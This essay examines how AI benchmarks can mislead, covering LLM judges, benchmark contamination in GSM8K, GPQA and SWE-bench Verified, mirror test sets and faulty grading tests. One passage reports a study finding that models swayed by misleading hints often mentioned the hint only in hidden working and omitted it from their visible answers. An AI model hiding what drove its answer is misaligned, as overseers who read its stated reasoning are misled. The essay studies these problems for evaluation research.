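Better judges now exist, at least for final answers. Sharma and colleagues had three strong models grade the same answers, and each pair agreed on 95% to 97% of them. Switching between these judges changed no model's overall score by more than 1.6 points. Weaker judges did much worse. Llama-3.1-8B was 14 points more lenient than the main judge, and Qwen3-14B was 8 points stricter. But Sharma and colleagues told the judges to ignore the reasoning, so the test doesn't show how well the judges would grade steps.

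*PRISM-Bench* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether models can grade steps, since they must find the first wrong step in a solution. For each of 1,044 visual puzzles from an exercise book, o3 rewrote the printed solution as numbered steps, then planted a mistake at a randomly chosen step and adjusted the later steps to fit. Human annotators checked that the position of the mistake was clear. Skywork-R1V3 did best of the 21 models tested, finding the mistake 62.3% of the time. GPT-5 found it 52.6% of the time, and o3, which had planted the mistakes, 47.9%.

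Models often misplaced the error, choosing either a later step where the contradiction became obvious or an earlier step that was correct. Judging is easier for GPT-4o in PuzzleWorld because it can compare the solution with the reference steps. A judge without those steps would probably be unreliable at finding where a solution went wrong.

### Does the written solution show how the model got there?

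Li and colleagues graded the solutions that models wrote, which may leave out some of the models' reasoning. Reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem at length before they write a solution, and OpenAI doesn't show users the full working. If o3 tried binary and semaphore in its hidden working but mentioned only Morse in its solution, even a perfect grader would think it hadn't considered the alternatives, when it had considered them and failed to recognise the right one.

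*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found that models often leave things out in this way. Young gave 12 open-weight models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the hinted answer, it mentioned the hint in its working but not in its visible answer 55.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. The first figure ranged from 20% to 95% across models. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, some as ordinary as "source" and "pattern", so the long working text probably contained some by accident. Models may also be more likely to omit a leaked answer key than an abandoned idea about Morse code. Even with these limits, the results show that a visible answer is not a full record of the working.

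A model's written steps can also mislead a reader about which of them mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's importance by cutting off small Qwen models' solutions to mathematics problems after each step and having the model finish 50 times from that point. A step counted as important if adding it made the model much more likely to reach its original answer. In one solution, two remarks about a possible error looked much alike, but one changed nothing and the other exposed a wrong sign, raising the chance of reaching the final answer from 52% to 94%.

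Fewer than one step in 40 made a clear difference, and judges reading only the text were bad at identifying those steps. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum achievable given the noise in the data. Trained judges reached about half of that maximum on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on solutions that ended in a correct answer.

This is less damaging to PuzzleWorld because GPT-4o has the simpler task of deciding whether a particular step is present. The analysis of o3's 30 failures is more open to this criticism, because Li and colleagues had to say which step was responsible. But they had the reference steps to guide them, and they were studying wrong answers, where Du and colleagues found the text most informative.

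Some evidence also suggests that the steps written by o4-mini, a close relative of o3, affect its answers. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one step at a time and checking whether the answer changed. o4-mini's answer changed 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, whereas for most general-purpose models, removing a step usually made no difference. The tasks included school mathematics and judging whether a film review is positive, which are far simpler than a puzzle hunt. A capable model may also redo a missing step, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the step was useless.

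PuzzleWorld's scores are therefore best read as describing the solutions that models write. If o3 answers every clue and then traces the wrong path, its written solution is good evidence that it failed at that step, but weaker evidence of why it failed, and especially of what else it considered.

### Training on the steps

Li and colleagues also trained InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on the reference steps for 80% of the puzzles and tested it on the other 20%. Its stepwise accuracy rose from 4.78% to 11.00%, but the share of puzzles it solved stayed at 0.76%, which is one puzzle out of about 132. Training on the final answers alone lowered stepwise accuracy to 2.96%, and the model solved no puzzles, though a drop from one to none means little.

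The gain in stepwise accuracy is about a third of a step per puzzle. The model may have become better at starting puzzles. It may also have learned to write in the annotators' style, with one action and one result per step, which makes it easier for GPT-4o to find a match. Comparing it with a model trained only on answers can't separate these explanations, because that model never saw the annotators' style. A better comparison would be with a model trained on steps in the same style but with wrong results.

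Li and colleagues argue that the training also improved reasoning on other tests. Accuracy on rebus puzzles, which represent phrases with pictures and the placement of words, rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Results were mixed on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images. The percentages fit MathVista's standard subset of 1,000 questions exactly, so the changes can be converted into numbers of questions.

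| MathVista category | Before | After | Change in questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 65.87% | 66.35% | +1 of 208 |
| Visual questions | 32.40% | 39.11% | +12 of 179 |
| Textbook questions | 63.92% | 60.13% | −6 of 158 |
| Word problems | 62.37% | 59.14% | −6 of 186 |

The trained model answered one more of the 731 questions correctly across the four categories. The gain in geometry, which Li and colleagues describe as significant, is a single question. The gain on visual questions is more promising and worth trying to replicate. It is unclear which model they trained for this part, since they name InternVL3 in one place and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in another.

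Publishing the steps for both training and evaluation creates a conflict. Stepwise accuracy is informative when a model has to find the steps for itself. Once a developer has trained a model on them, a high score may mean only that it remembers the solutions or imitates their form. Li and colleagues held back a fifth of the puzzles in their own experiment, but no rule stops a developer from training on all 667. This would do more damage than leaked answers, because a model that had memorised the steps would score well on both stepwise and final-answer accuracy. New puzzles from Puzzled Pint would restore the test for a while, but someone would have to write the steps for each one.

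### Checking moves against rules

Some puzzles need neither human-written steps nor an LLM judge. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, a program checks each move against the puzzle's rules. If a model shades two neighbouring squares in a puzzle that forbids it, the program reports the broken rule and marks the squares. The moves can come in any order, so solvers aren't penalised for taking an unusual route.

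Models can use these messages to correct themselves. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting solved 20.2% in a single attempt and 56.0% when it could make moves, check the board and start again. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking improved only from 28.6% to 33.3%. The error messages don't explain all of GPT-5.2's gain, because the interactive version also gave models many more turns, with a median of 29 per attempt. In the full single-attempt test, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests at that setting also failed before it returned anything. Each figure comes from one run, and there is no human score for comparison.

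A rule check can also miss a wrong move when it is made. Suppose a model writes a 5 in a sudoku square where the solution has a 7. If no other 5 is in the same row, column or block, the move is legal and the program accepts it. The contradiction may appear only twenty moves later, in a different part of the grid. The program then correctly reports which rule the board breaks, but not where the reasoning went wrong. Since each puzzle has exactly one solution, an evaluator could find the first wrong entry by comparing the board with the solution.

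This method can't replace PuzzleWorld's reference steps, because it needs rules that are known in advance. In a puzzle hunt, working out the rules is most of the task. A program could not have identified the third line of music in the puzzle o3 attempted as semaphore unless someone had first written that down.

PRISM-Bench includes a different kind of check, in which models look for a mistake planted in a solution they are given. The earlier ProcessBench (2024) similarly had models look for the first mistake in written solutions to mathematics problems. Every model in PRISM-Bench sees the same flawed solution, so the scoring is exact and needs no LLM judge. But the task measures how well a model finds planted mistakes, which may not be the mistakes it makes itself.

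Qian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.62, between finding mistakes and solving the puzzles, which they take as evidence that the two are different skills. But most of their models solved between 21% and 29% of the puzzles, about what they would get by guessing if there were four options. Differences among models that are mostly guessing are largely noise, which would weaken the correlation even if the skills were closely related.

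### Could the steps have stayed private?

Much of PuzzleWorld's diagnosis doesn't depend on publishing the steps. An organisation with a private test set could write reference steps, grade models against them and publish only the averages. Readers could still have learned that o3 and the novices differ in partial credit, and that spatial steps caused 16 of 30 failures. The steps would also have stayed out of training data, so the same diagnosis would work on later models.

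Using GPT-4o as the judge would send OpenAI, one of the companies being tested, a complete worked solution to each puzzle, which is more useful to a developer than the question alone. The evaluator could instead use human graders or run an open-weight judge on its own machines. An open-weight judge would need to be strong, given how inaccurately Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B did the simpler job of grading answers.

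Outsiders would lose the ability to question the diagnosis. They could still recalculate averages, as in the table above, but they couldn't look for the faulty steps that probably remain, regrade o3's solutions with a better judge, or decide for themselves whether a failure was really spatial. Those checks matter more for steps than for final answers because grading steps depends heavily on how an annotator divided up a solution and how a judge read it.

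An evaluator could get most of both benefits by publishing the steps for a random sample of puzzles, along with the models' solutions and the judge's verdicts, and keeping the rest private. Outsiders could then estimate how often the steps and the grading are wrong, and developers could train only on the published part. This is no longer possible for EnigmaEval's existing puzzles, because Scale Labs has released the complete dataset.

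## GSM8K and its private copy: how much do public questions inflate scores?

To measure how much publishing questions inflates scores, researchers need to test the same models on two equally hard sets of questions, one public and one private. EnigmaEval and PuzzleWorld don't provide such a pair, but Scale AI created one in 2024 by writing a private copy of GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems.

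OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. Its problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). Each problem comes with a worked solution in which tags mark the calculations. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

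The worked solutions made GSM8K useful for teaching models as well as testing them. When a model is tested, the prompt usually includes five solved training problems before each question. By June 2024, reported scores for the best models were above 95%, so the test could no longer separate them, though it still separates weaker ones. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from 25.1% to 86.5% for nine open models that have had only the first stage of training.

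### Writing a second GSM8K

A mirror set is a new set of questions written to match an old benchmark in style and difficulty. If a model does much better on the old questions than on the new ones, its old score is probably inflated. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced a mirror set for GSM8K called GSM1k, which Scale paid people to write without help from language models.

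Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one that took as many. Zhang and colleagues estimated the number of steps by counting the calculation tags in GSM8K's solutions, so the public annotations helped them build the private copy. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and Scale discarded it if their answers differed from the writer's. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a final audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for a model, so Scale dropped another 170 to make the two sets more similar. The remaining 1,205 problems cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 each, including the checks.

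Zhang and colleagues tested how well GSM1k matches GSM8K in several ways. In one test, they paid people to find the odd one out among four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the problems look alike, though they could still differ in difficulty.

The evidence that the two sets are equally difficult is weaker. In 15 minutes, 14 annotators solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K, compared with 4.36 from GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K or slightly easier. But with so few annotators, the results are also compatible with GSM1k being around 10% slower to solve. Zhang and colleagues also tested two older models that should not have seen GSM8K and found little difference between their scores on the two sets. One was GPT-2, but its largest version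 scored only 0.9% on GSM8K and 0.7% on GSM1k, which is too low to show which set is harder.

### Measuring the gap

The measure is a subtraction:

gap = score on the public set − score on the mirror set

Suppose a model scores 85% on 1,200 public questions and 80% on 1,200 mirror questions. The gap is 5 points, but different questions would have given a slightly different gap. Its standard error is the square root of (0.85 × 0.15 / 1,200) + (0.80 × 0.20 / 1,200), or about 1.55 points. A 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 8 points. A 2-point gap on sets of this size would be weak evidence of a real difference. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

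Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for 63 models. These are some of their results.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.7% | 80.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 89.5% | 89.0% | 0.6 |
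| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |

The largest drop was 8 points. The first preprint had put it at 13, and Al-Lawati and colleagues were still quoting that figure in 2026. Seventeen models lost more than chance would normally explain, while two gained by a similar margin. If no model had a real gap, we'd expect about three such results among 63 models, split between gains and losses. (Zhang and colleagues call their significance test two-sided, but the p-values they print are one-sided. The count here uses the two-sided test.)

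The drops in score from GSM8K to GSM1k were most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families. The leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed no clear drop. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems: Phi-2 got half of GSM1k right, so it had not simply memorised answers.

Zhang and colleagues graded responses with a program that took the last number as the answer, which penalised models that kept writing after reaching it. On Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, where people picked out the final answers, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k, compared with 82.4% under the program. That difference is larger than any gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores in the study, but it has little effect on those gaps as long as the program makes the same mistakes on both sets.

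### When the new questions are harder

A gap can also appear because the mirror set is harder. If a model that had seen neither set would score 3 points lower on the mirror, only 2 of the 5 points in the example above would be inflation. With a margin of error of 3 points, the true inflation could easily be zero.

*Excess Separability* (2026) makes this objection to GSM1k and adds that a model may be overfitted to GSM8K's typical wording without having memorised any problems. It suggests testing whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart from incidental features of the questions. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets are probably well matched on those features. The paper also proposes looking for signs of exposure in a model's internal activity, which would provide a second kind of evidence that could disagree with the scores.

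Comparing models with each other partly controls for any difference in difficulty between the two tests. Math-Shepherd, a small model tuned for mathematics, and Llama 3 70B scored about the same on GSM8K, but Math-Shepherd lost 6 points more on GSM1k, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points. A general difference in difficulty can't account for this gap, because it should have lowered both scores by about the same amount. Some feature of GSM1k that wasn't matched to GSM8K might still be especially hard for small models.

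### Why strong models showed no gap

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the leading models show little sign of a gap. Their developers may have been more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or the models may be good enough at arithmetic that having seen the questions hardly matters. The researchers lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was, by their account, the only Mistral model with no sign of a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. But Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 had a gap of only 0.9 points, well within chance, which weakens this argument.

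Simple arithmetic gives a better reason to favour their view. Let *a* be the share of questions a model can solve without help, and *m* the share of public answers it remembers. Remembering an answer raises the score only when the model would otherwise get the question wrong. So if the model is equally likely to remember answers to easy and hard questions, its public score is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*), and the gap between its public and private scores is *m*(1 − *a*).

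For Phi-2, *a* is about 50% and the gap is 6.3 points, so *m* would be about 13%. If GPT-4o had memorized the same share of answers, its gap would be only 0.9 points, because it can solve 93% of the problems without memorization. Its measured gap was 0.2 points, give or take 2 points. GPT-4o could have memorized 29% of the answers, the figure the same calculation gives for Math-Shepherd, without producing a clear gap.

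GSM1k shows that the leading models' GSM8K scores were inflated by a couple of points at most, but those models may still have seen the questions. The same amount of leakage would raise scores more on a harder test. A model that could solve 39% of EnigmaEval on its own would gain about six points if it had memorized a tenth of the answers.

### Was it memory?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gaps came from memorised questions by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to the GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.36. The abstract calls this figure a squared correlation, which would make the relationship much stronger. However, the reported p-value of 0.03 fits an ordinary correlation of 0.36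 among about 37 models, so the figure is probably not squared. Memorised text would then explain only about an eighth of the variation in how the models rank by gap.

Some models also don't fit the pattern. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the test problems but had almost no gap. Their training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems, which evidently did not inflate their scores. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it assigned the problems fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training, which rewarded correct steps on synthetic data, taught it the reasoning for GSM8K problems without including the problems. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it, which is a form of adaptive overfitting.

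### GSM1k is now public

GSM1k was only semi-private after Scale tested commercial models on it. Zhang and colleagues thought the companies behind those models were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept a few extra problems out of the set in case they did.

They also promised to release everything by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Scale AI retired its GSM1k leaderboard in January 2025, when the top five models were within 1.5 points of each other. The old leaderboard page still describes only 50 problems as public, but Scale's *gsm1k* repository on Hugging Face now has more than a thousand. Jeff Da, one of the paper's authors, uploaded the data around March 2025.

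The release lets outsiders check the problems and rerun the comparison on old models. It has questions and answers but no worked solutions, so it is less useful than GSM8K for finding where a model went wrong. It also can't provide a clean comparison for models trained since, because their training data may include the problems. Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment on a 2026 model would have to pay for new ones.

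### Leaking answers on purpose

An experimenter can avoid having to match two test sets by controlling what a model sees. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) did this with 2,048 newly written tasks. In an invented example of such a task, the model must complete a database query that lists customers whose spending exceeds the limit registered under the code K7. It chooses from four possible limits, and nothing in the task reveals which is right. A program puts the model's choice into the query, runs it on hidden data and compares the result with the correct one.

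Singh trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that can be added to a model. One was trained on the registered values for half of the tasks, and the other on the values for the rest. Each task therefore has two scores at the same difficulty, one from a model trained on its answer and one from a model that wasn't. Singh repeated this with two models and two kinds of task.

| Model and task | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
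|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database queries | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database queries | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

Exposure raised the score every time, and all the gains were too large to be due to chance. Rewording a task barely reduced them. Restructuring it, by changing the layout of the database or the programming interface, cut two of the four gains by about half or more.

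The design is strong for showing cause and effect, but the sizes of the gains don't carry over to ordinary benchmarks. Without exposure, a model can only guess a registered value, whereas it can work out the answer to a GSM8K problem. Singh also repeated each training record 32 times and applied the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength, and other settings would presumably have given larger or smaller gains. The reworded tasks rely on the same registered value, so a model could look it up by its code regardless of the wording. Reworded reasoning problems are a harder test of whether leakage survives paraphrase.

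### Reworded questions and the limits of a mirror

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, a version of the Olmo 3 study described earlier. They converted about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's public training text, including 1% of the main training data, into numerical representations of meaning and looked for passages close to benchmark questions. A language model then judged whether the closest passages were equivalent to the questions, and the researchers checked 190 of its judgements by hand.

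Besides the reworded programming exercises, they found exact copies of 70% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles like the one about Ana's pets. The copies were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for correct answers. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of such material by training Olmo 3 further on half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of mystery stories with no equivalents in the training data they searched, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, with little difference between training on exact copies and on reworded ones. On the MBPP programming exercises, exact copies added 17 points on the half the model had seen and 2 on the other half, while reworded copies added 9 and 7. On ZebraLogic, exact copies raised scores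 a great deal, but reworded ones had almost no effect.

The model learned from solutions written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the gain could have come from imitating better reasoning. But training on passages that were only similar, not equivalent, to the benchmark questions barely helped on MuSR or MBPP, which suggests that equivalence contributed to the gain.

These results show a weakness in mirror sets. If training on half of MuSR raises scores on the other half by 20 points, it would probably raise scores on a faithful mirror of MuSR too. The gap between MuSR and its mirror would then be close to zero, even though training left the model's score on a different set of mystery puzzles unchanged. GSM1k has the same limitation. A model with a small gap does as well on new problems in the style of GSM8K, but it may still do worse on arithmetic problems in another style.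 Keeping the mirror private doesn't help, because the model has learned the style from public questions.

### The GPQA leak disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that reworded test questions had leaked into the training data for Soofi S, its open model for German and English. Part of that data came from QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to contain reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. Soon after QA-base was released, outsiders found that it contained reworded GPQA test questions, in English and in German translation. Droste and colleagues confirmed the error and explained it in a revised report.

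Benchmarks are usually divided into training and test questions, but GPQA has only test questions, which Hugging Face labels "train" by default. The consortium's software selected data by that label, so it included every GPQA question. The same error affected three other tests, including TruthfulQA, but the report contained no scores on those.

Soofi S's score on GPQA-Diamond, the best-known part of the test, rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during the later stage of training, which corresponds to 22 more correct answers out of 198. Nobody can tell how many of the 22 came from the leak. Scores on uncontaminated tests rose over the same period, by 9 points on one science test and 18 on a coding test, and the GPQA score climbed gradually. Droste and colleagues monitored these scores during training and saw nothing wrong. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found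 that statistical methods of detecting contamination are also unreliable for reasoning models, because even a short round of reinforcement learning can hide the signs they rely on.

The consortium's software couldn't have collected GPQA if it had been private. Outsiders caught the leak because they could read both the test and the training data, but most developers don't publish their training data, so a similar mistake in one of their models could go unnoticed indefinitely.

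Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model they had compared, and released a corrected dataset. They now check each source against a list of approved training questions, which should prevent a repeat. They will also search for text that overlaps with their tests, but that is poor at catching paraphrases. One version of Soofi S had already trained on the uncorrected dataset, so any GPQA score for that version is still suspect.

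### Practising for the test

The consortium's original plan is more debatable. It meant to train on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, which would probably raise scores on those benchmarks without leaking any test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and say it isn't malpractice. Students who work through past exam papers aren't cheating either, but if only one of two students has done so, their marks are a poor guide to which is better at the subject.

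They propose training every model on the same relevant data before comparing them. They did this for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which newer models had seemed to score higher than older ones for the same amount of computing power. After this training, old and new models followed the same trend, according to the project page of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where Hardt is a director. Much of the apparent progress on MMLU had come from better preparation for the test.

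Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this into a general method and found that it made models' rankings more consistent across benchmarks. They present it as an addition to ordinary testing, which is still the better guide to how a model will perform as sold. For example, a company choosing a model for its accounts department has no reason to discount the training that made it good at accounting.

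Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave one small model 1,000 practice examples from each of several datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which dataset the examples came from.

One proposed method needs only one solved example. The model practises on that example, then on the test questions without their answers, and is rewarded whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Seven-billion-parameter models that other researchers had tuned for reasoning initially scored an average of 27 points higher than the untuned original. After this practice, the lead almost disappeared. Models that had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept some of their advantage, so some of the tuning did more than prepare models for the test.

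Wang and Heckel found that models given further training on test questions did almost as well on a half of the test kept out of that training. This makes it unlikely that the further training overfitted the models to particular questions, but there could still have been an earlier leak. If the original model's training data already included MATH500, the further training might simply have helped it recall the answers.

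The holder of a private test could use either method on open models without publishing anything, by training them on its own machines. This is harder with commercial models, because their makers would have to do the training or offer it as a service. The holder would then have to give the makers practice questions similar to the hidden ones, which would reveal the test's style.

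## SWE-bench Verified: an open benchmark retired in 2026

Faulty grading can also make a benchmark score wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a public test of how well models repair software, had this problem, and its answers had also leaked. OpenAI released it in August 2024, stopped using it in February 2026, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

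Each task comes from an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. The model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug itself. A program then runs two groups of tests that the model isn't shown, and the model's fix has to pass them all. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the other checks that the rest of the software still works. The tests also come from the project, and they were on the web before the benchmark existed, as were the bug report and the human fix.

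In the original SWE-bench of 2023, some tests rejected correct fixes and some bug reports were too vague to act on. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that AI companies soon quoted scores on this set whenever they released a model, and that the scores were also used in sales presentations and purchasing decisions. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains.

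### Tests that reject correct repairs

OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original repair. One report is a request for pylint, a tool for analysing Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report, so a repair that gives the function another name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the report didn't mention. One human repair to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults, and its tests cover all three, but the model is told about only one. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

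Faulty tasks limit the top score. If 10% of tasks reject every correct repair, a perfect solver scores 90%, and a higher score needs another explanation, such as prior knowledge of what the tests require. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which would make the maximum score 83.6%, or lower if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit are also faulty. The leading models, at 80.9%, would have had almost no room to improve.

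Yet Anthropic later reported 95% for Claude Fable 5, according to *SWE-bench Pro*, a page on which Morph, a seller of coding tools, collects published scores. That is 475 of the 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones.

This is suspicious but doesn't prove exposure, because OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so some may be solvable. A model that knows a project's conventions may choose the expected name or error message without having seen the solution. A later study, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), found that 30 leading systems passed an average of 31% of the tasks whose tests seemed to demand unstated details. If a perfect solver also passed 31% of the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be about 89%. Claude Fable 5 still scores above that. The 30 systems may also have passed some of their tasks from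 memory.

### What three models remembered

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an option called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning includes a statement that Django, the web framework involved, added such an option in about version 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was not supposed to give it. Faulty tests therefore increase the advantage a model gets from leaks, because a model that remembers the original fix can include the details that the bug report leaves out.

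To check other models for leaked benchmark material, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the answers and used it to prompt three models about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out memorized material. OpenAI published one striking example for each model.

| Model | What it was told | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task's ID and part of the fault report | The exact two-line repair |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The ID and a description of the change | The right file and function, with a comment and several lines of code quoted word for word |
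| Gemini 3 Flash | The ID only | A close version of the fault report and the exact repair, with line numbers |

Gemini's answer is the most convincing, because the ID gives no clue to what was wrong with the software. GPT-5.2 was given a hint that described the fault, so a good programmer might write the same two lines, although they include a password check that wasn't in the hint. Claude's answer is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests, because the lines it quoted were in the old code and the human repair deleted them. Claude could have memorised them from an earlier copy of the project without seeing the repair.

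OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark during training. Its examples show that models had seen some of the material, but it didn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so readers can't calculate how much exposure raised the scores. OpenAI also had a competitive interest, since Claude Opus 4.5 led its own GPT-5.2 on the benchmark by 80.9% to 80.0%. But the tasks are public, so sceptics can check the examples by asking the models the same questions.

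### What outsiders found

Publishing the benchmark made these leaks possible, but it also let people outside OpenAI look for faulty tasks. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University had two language models judge, from each bug report and its tests, whether a reasonable, correct fix could fail. Both models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. In one of these, a date form in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. According to the bug report, the form only needs to stop crashing, but the tests require it to return exactly "0-0-0".

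Together, the two models caught 89% of the tasks known to be faulty and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be sound. These were clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks may be lower.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and reran 2,186 repairs that the original tests had rejected, of which 61% now passed. Loosening tests also lets some bad repairs through. When they made the model loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the rejected repairs passed. Counting every newly accepted repair as correct would add between 7 and 12 points to the scores of the 30 leading systems, which Aggarwal and Hu treat as an upper limit. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so the loosened tests are not an independent check on its verdicts.

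Tests can also pass repairs that a project's maintainers would reject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 AI-written repairs, and they would have rejected many that had passed the tests (*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026). But the maintainers were strict, and accepted only 68% of a set of human-written repairs that the projects had adopted.

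These studies needed the fault reports and the tests, and Aggarwal and Hu also needed the failed repairs that other teams had published. Only the owner of a private test set can do such work on it, and a faulty task that every model fails may simply look hard. Making a benchmark public doesn't ensure that anyone will check it for faults, though. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published its audit, and three engineers had already reviewed each task without catching the faults.

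### SWE-bench Pro and its three parts

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The human-written fixes for its tasks average 107 lines of code across four files. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
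| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from 18 start-ups | Scores only |

The commercial part is semi-private, because Scale has tested companies' models on it. The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic attached notes about possible memorisation to SWE-bench Pro scores, as Ganhotra points out, so the licences were at best a partial barrier.

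Models score lower on the commercial part. The first three rows below come from Deng and colleagues, and the others from Morph's copy of Scale's 2026 leaderboards.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
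| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

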